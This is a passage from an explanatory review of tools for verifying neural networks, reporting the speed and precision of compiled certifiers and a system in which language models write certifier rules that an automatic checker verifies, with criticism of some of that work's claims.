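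The proof treats all values as real numbers, so it doesn't address floating point. For example, rewriting a sum as a matrix multiplication doesn't change the result in real arithmetic, but it can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. A certifier verified by ProveSound and generated by Neuton can still produce bounds that are slightly too tight.

### Speed

For the Neuton paper, Singh and colleagues compiled eight certifiers, each from a specification of 11 to 67 lines. They ran the certifiers on 32 networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs, with a time limit of 200 seconds per network. Four of the eight already had hand-written versions in the libraries auto_LiRPA, ERAN or IVAN (a library from the Illinois group). The table gives Neuton's speed relative to each library, so a number above 1 means Neuton was faster. CROWN-IBP combines IBP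 with linear bounds like CROWN's.

| Certifier | Library | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | auto_LiRPA | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| IBP | IVAN | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | auto_LiRPA | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| DeepZ | IVAN | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepZ | ERAN | 24.7 | 16 |
| DeepPoly | auto_LiRPA | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DeepPoly | IVAN | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepPoly | ERAN | 13.3 | 12 |

The main text of the paper reports mean speedups, which overstate Neuton's typical performance because a few networks have large speedups. On the typical network, Neuton's version of IBP is slower than IVAN's, even though its mean speedup is almost threefold. For DeepPoly, Neuton was faster than auto_LiRPA on only 9 of the 32 networks. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to optimisations in auto_LiRPA that Neuton lacks, and to the overhead of supporting arbitrary stopping rules and sparse tables. Neuton's large advantage over ERAN is probably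 partly due to batching, since ERAN handles one image at a time while Neuton processed 10 or 100 together.

The program generated from 27 lines runs at roughly two-thirds of the speed of the best hand-optimised library, which is fast enough for research. It also used less memory. On the largest network, DeepPoly peaked at 21.3 GB with Neuton and 24.0 GB with auto_LiRPA.

### What running the new designs revealed

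ProveSound can prove that a certifier is sound, but the certifier has to be run to find out how well it performs. Two of the designs from 2025 performed worse than their authors had suggested.

Singh and colleagues had described PolyZ, which combines DeepPoly's bounds with DeepZ's symbolic expression, as more precise than either. When they ran it under the name PolyZono, it was exactly as precise as DeepPoly and slower on all 32 networks.

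The 2025 paper also predicted only a slight loss of precision from REUSE Cert, which stores traced-back bounds to avoid repeating the work. The compiled version was faster than DeepPoly on 24 networks, but mean precision fell from 74% to 53%. That is a large loss for most uses, although the speedup can also be large, as on one big convolutional network where REUSE Cert took 6.7 seconds instead of 34.5.

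The two designs that Singh and colleagues added for the Neuton paper did better. SkipPoly, which substitutes bounds from two layers back at each step of backsubstitution, matched DeepPoly's precision everywhere and was at least as fast on half of the networks. ZID uses DeepZ for the early layers, IBP for the middle ones and DeepPoly for the last. Its mean precision was 51%, between IBP's 23% and DeepPoly's 74%, and it ran faster than DeepPoly on every network.

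They also varied how many layers DeepPoly traces back before it stops, which takes a one-line edit. On some networks precision stopped improving immediately, and on others it kept improving all the way to the input layer. When precision levelled off early, stopping there made the analysis up to 139 times faster without losing precision. But the best depth varied between networks, and how a network was trained did not predict it. A fixed rule such as BALANCE Cert's two layers will therefore suit some networks and fail badly on others.

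### Letting a language model write the rules

A concise language with an automatic checker suits machine-written code, because a wrong answer does no harm if the checker rejects it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) describes a system that generates such code, built at Illinois on top of ConstraintFlow, ProveSound and Neuton.

The system gives a language model the definition of an operation, a description of the abstract shape, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two example rules. The model generates several transformers. A program checks them for errors such as unmatched brackets or wrong types, and a second model tries to repair any that fail. ProveSound then tries to prove the remaining transformers sound. If it succeeds for one, the search ends. Otherwise, the system picks the least unsound transformer and adds it and the counterexamples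 to the next prompt.

Gu and colleagues designed a cost function to rank the unsound candidates. It samples input values within each counterexample from the solver and measures how far the true output falls outside the candidate's bounds. It weights these violations more heavily where the operation is steep, and the cost is the largest weighted violation.

Their worked example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, 1 from x = 3 onwards, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. The model Llama 4 Maverick proposed a rule that, for inputs covering both kinks, used the same line as lower and upper bound:

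L = U = (x − l) / (u − l).

For inputs between −4 and 4, the line is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 it gives 7/8 but the true output is 1, so the upper bound is too low by 1/8. At x = −3 the lower bound is too high by the same amount. This counterexample adds a weighted error of about 0.014, and the worst of the three in the example adds 0.023. A sound rule needs two different lines, such as (x + 4)/7 for the upper bound and (x + 3)/7 for the lower bound on this range.

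Gu and colleagues also prove that the search reaches a sound rule in finitely many steps. The proof assumes that every step lowers the cost function by at least a fixed amount, which a language model is not guaranteed to do. In practice, the system stops after a set number of failed attempts.

Four models were tried on HardSigmoid. GPT-5 wrote a sound rule without any counterexamples, and GPT-4o needed several rounds. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more corrections. These are the best results from repeated runs, so they don't show how often each model succeeded.

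Gu and colleagues wrote that they chose HardSigmoid because no sound DeepPoly rule for it existed that a model could have memorised. But an April 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues reports that ProveSound verified such a rule in 2.2 seconds. Two of the synthesis paper's three authors had worked on that earlier paper. The models may never have seen the rule, but its existence weakens the claim that they produced something new.

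On real networks, GPT-5's rules for ReLU and HardTanh certified exactly as many images as hand-written ones. For other operations, the results varied much more than Gu and colleagues' phrase "consistently high precision" suggests. The rules certified every correctly classified image in two networks with HardSigmoid, but only 45% in one with ReLU6, 14% in one with ELU (a smooth variant of ReLU) and 12% in one with HardSwish. Gu and colleagues list no hand-written rules for comparison in these cases, though the 2025 paper had verified DeepPoly rules for ReLU6 and HardSwish. It's therefore hard to know whether the low percentages are due to loose rules or to networks that were not robust.

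ProveSound can't check the rules for ELU, GELU or Sigmoid because these involve exponentials or similar functions, so Gu and colleagues checked them by hand. They appear to have missed an error in the rule for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises, but the paper states that it always increases and takes the numerical bounds from the two ends of the input range. For inputs between −2 and 1, the rule would give a lower bound of about −0.05, which is higher than some of the function's actual values.

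The two polyhedral bounds for GELU do not have this fault. DeepPoly's full backsubstitution relies on those bounds, so the mistake did not necessarily produce false certificates in the experiments. But a certifier that stops backsubstitution at a GELU layer would use the wrong numbers directly.
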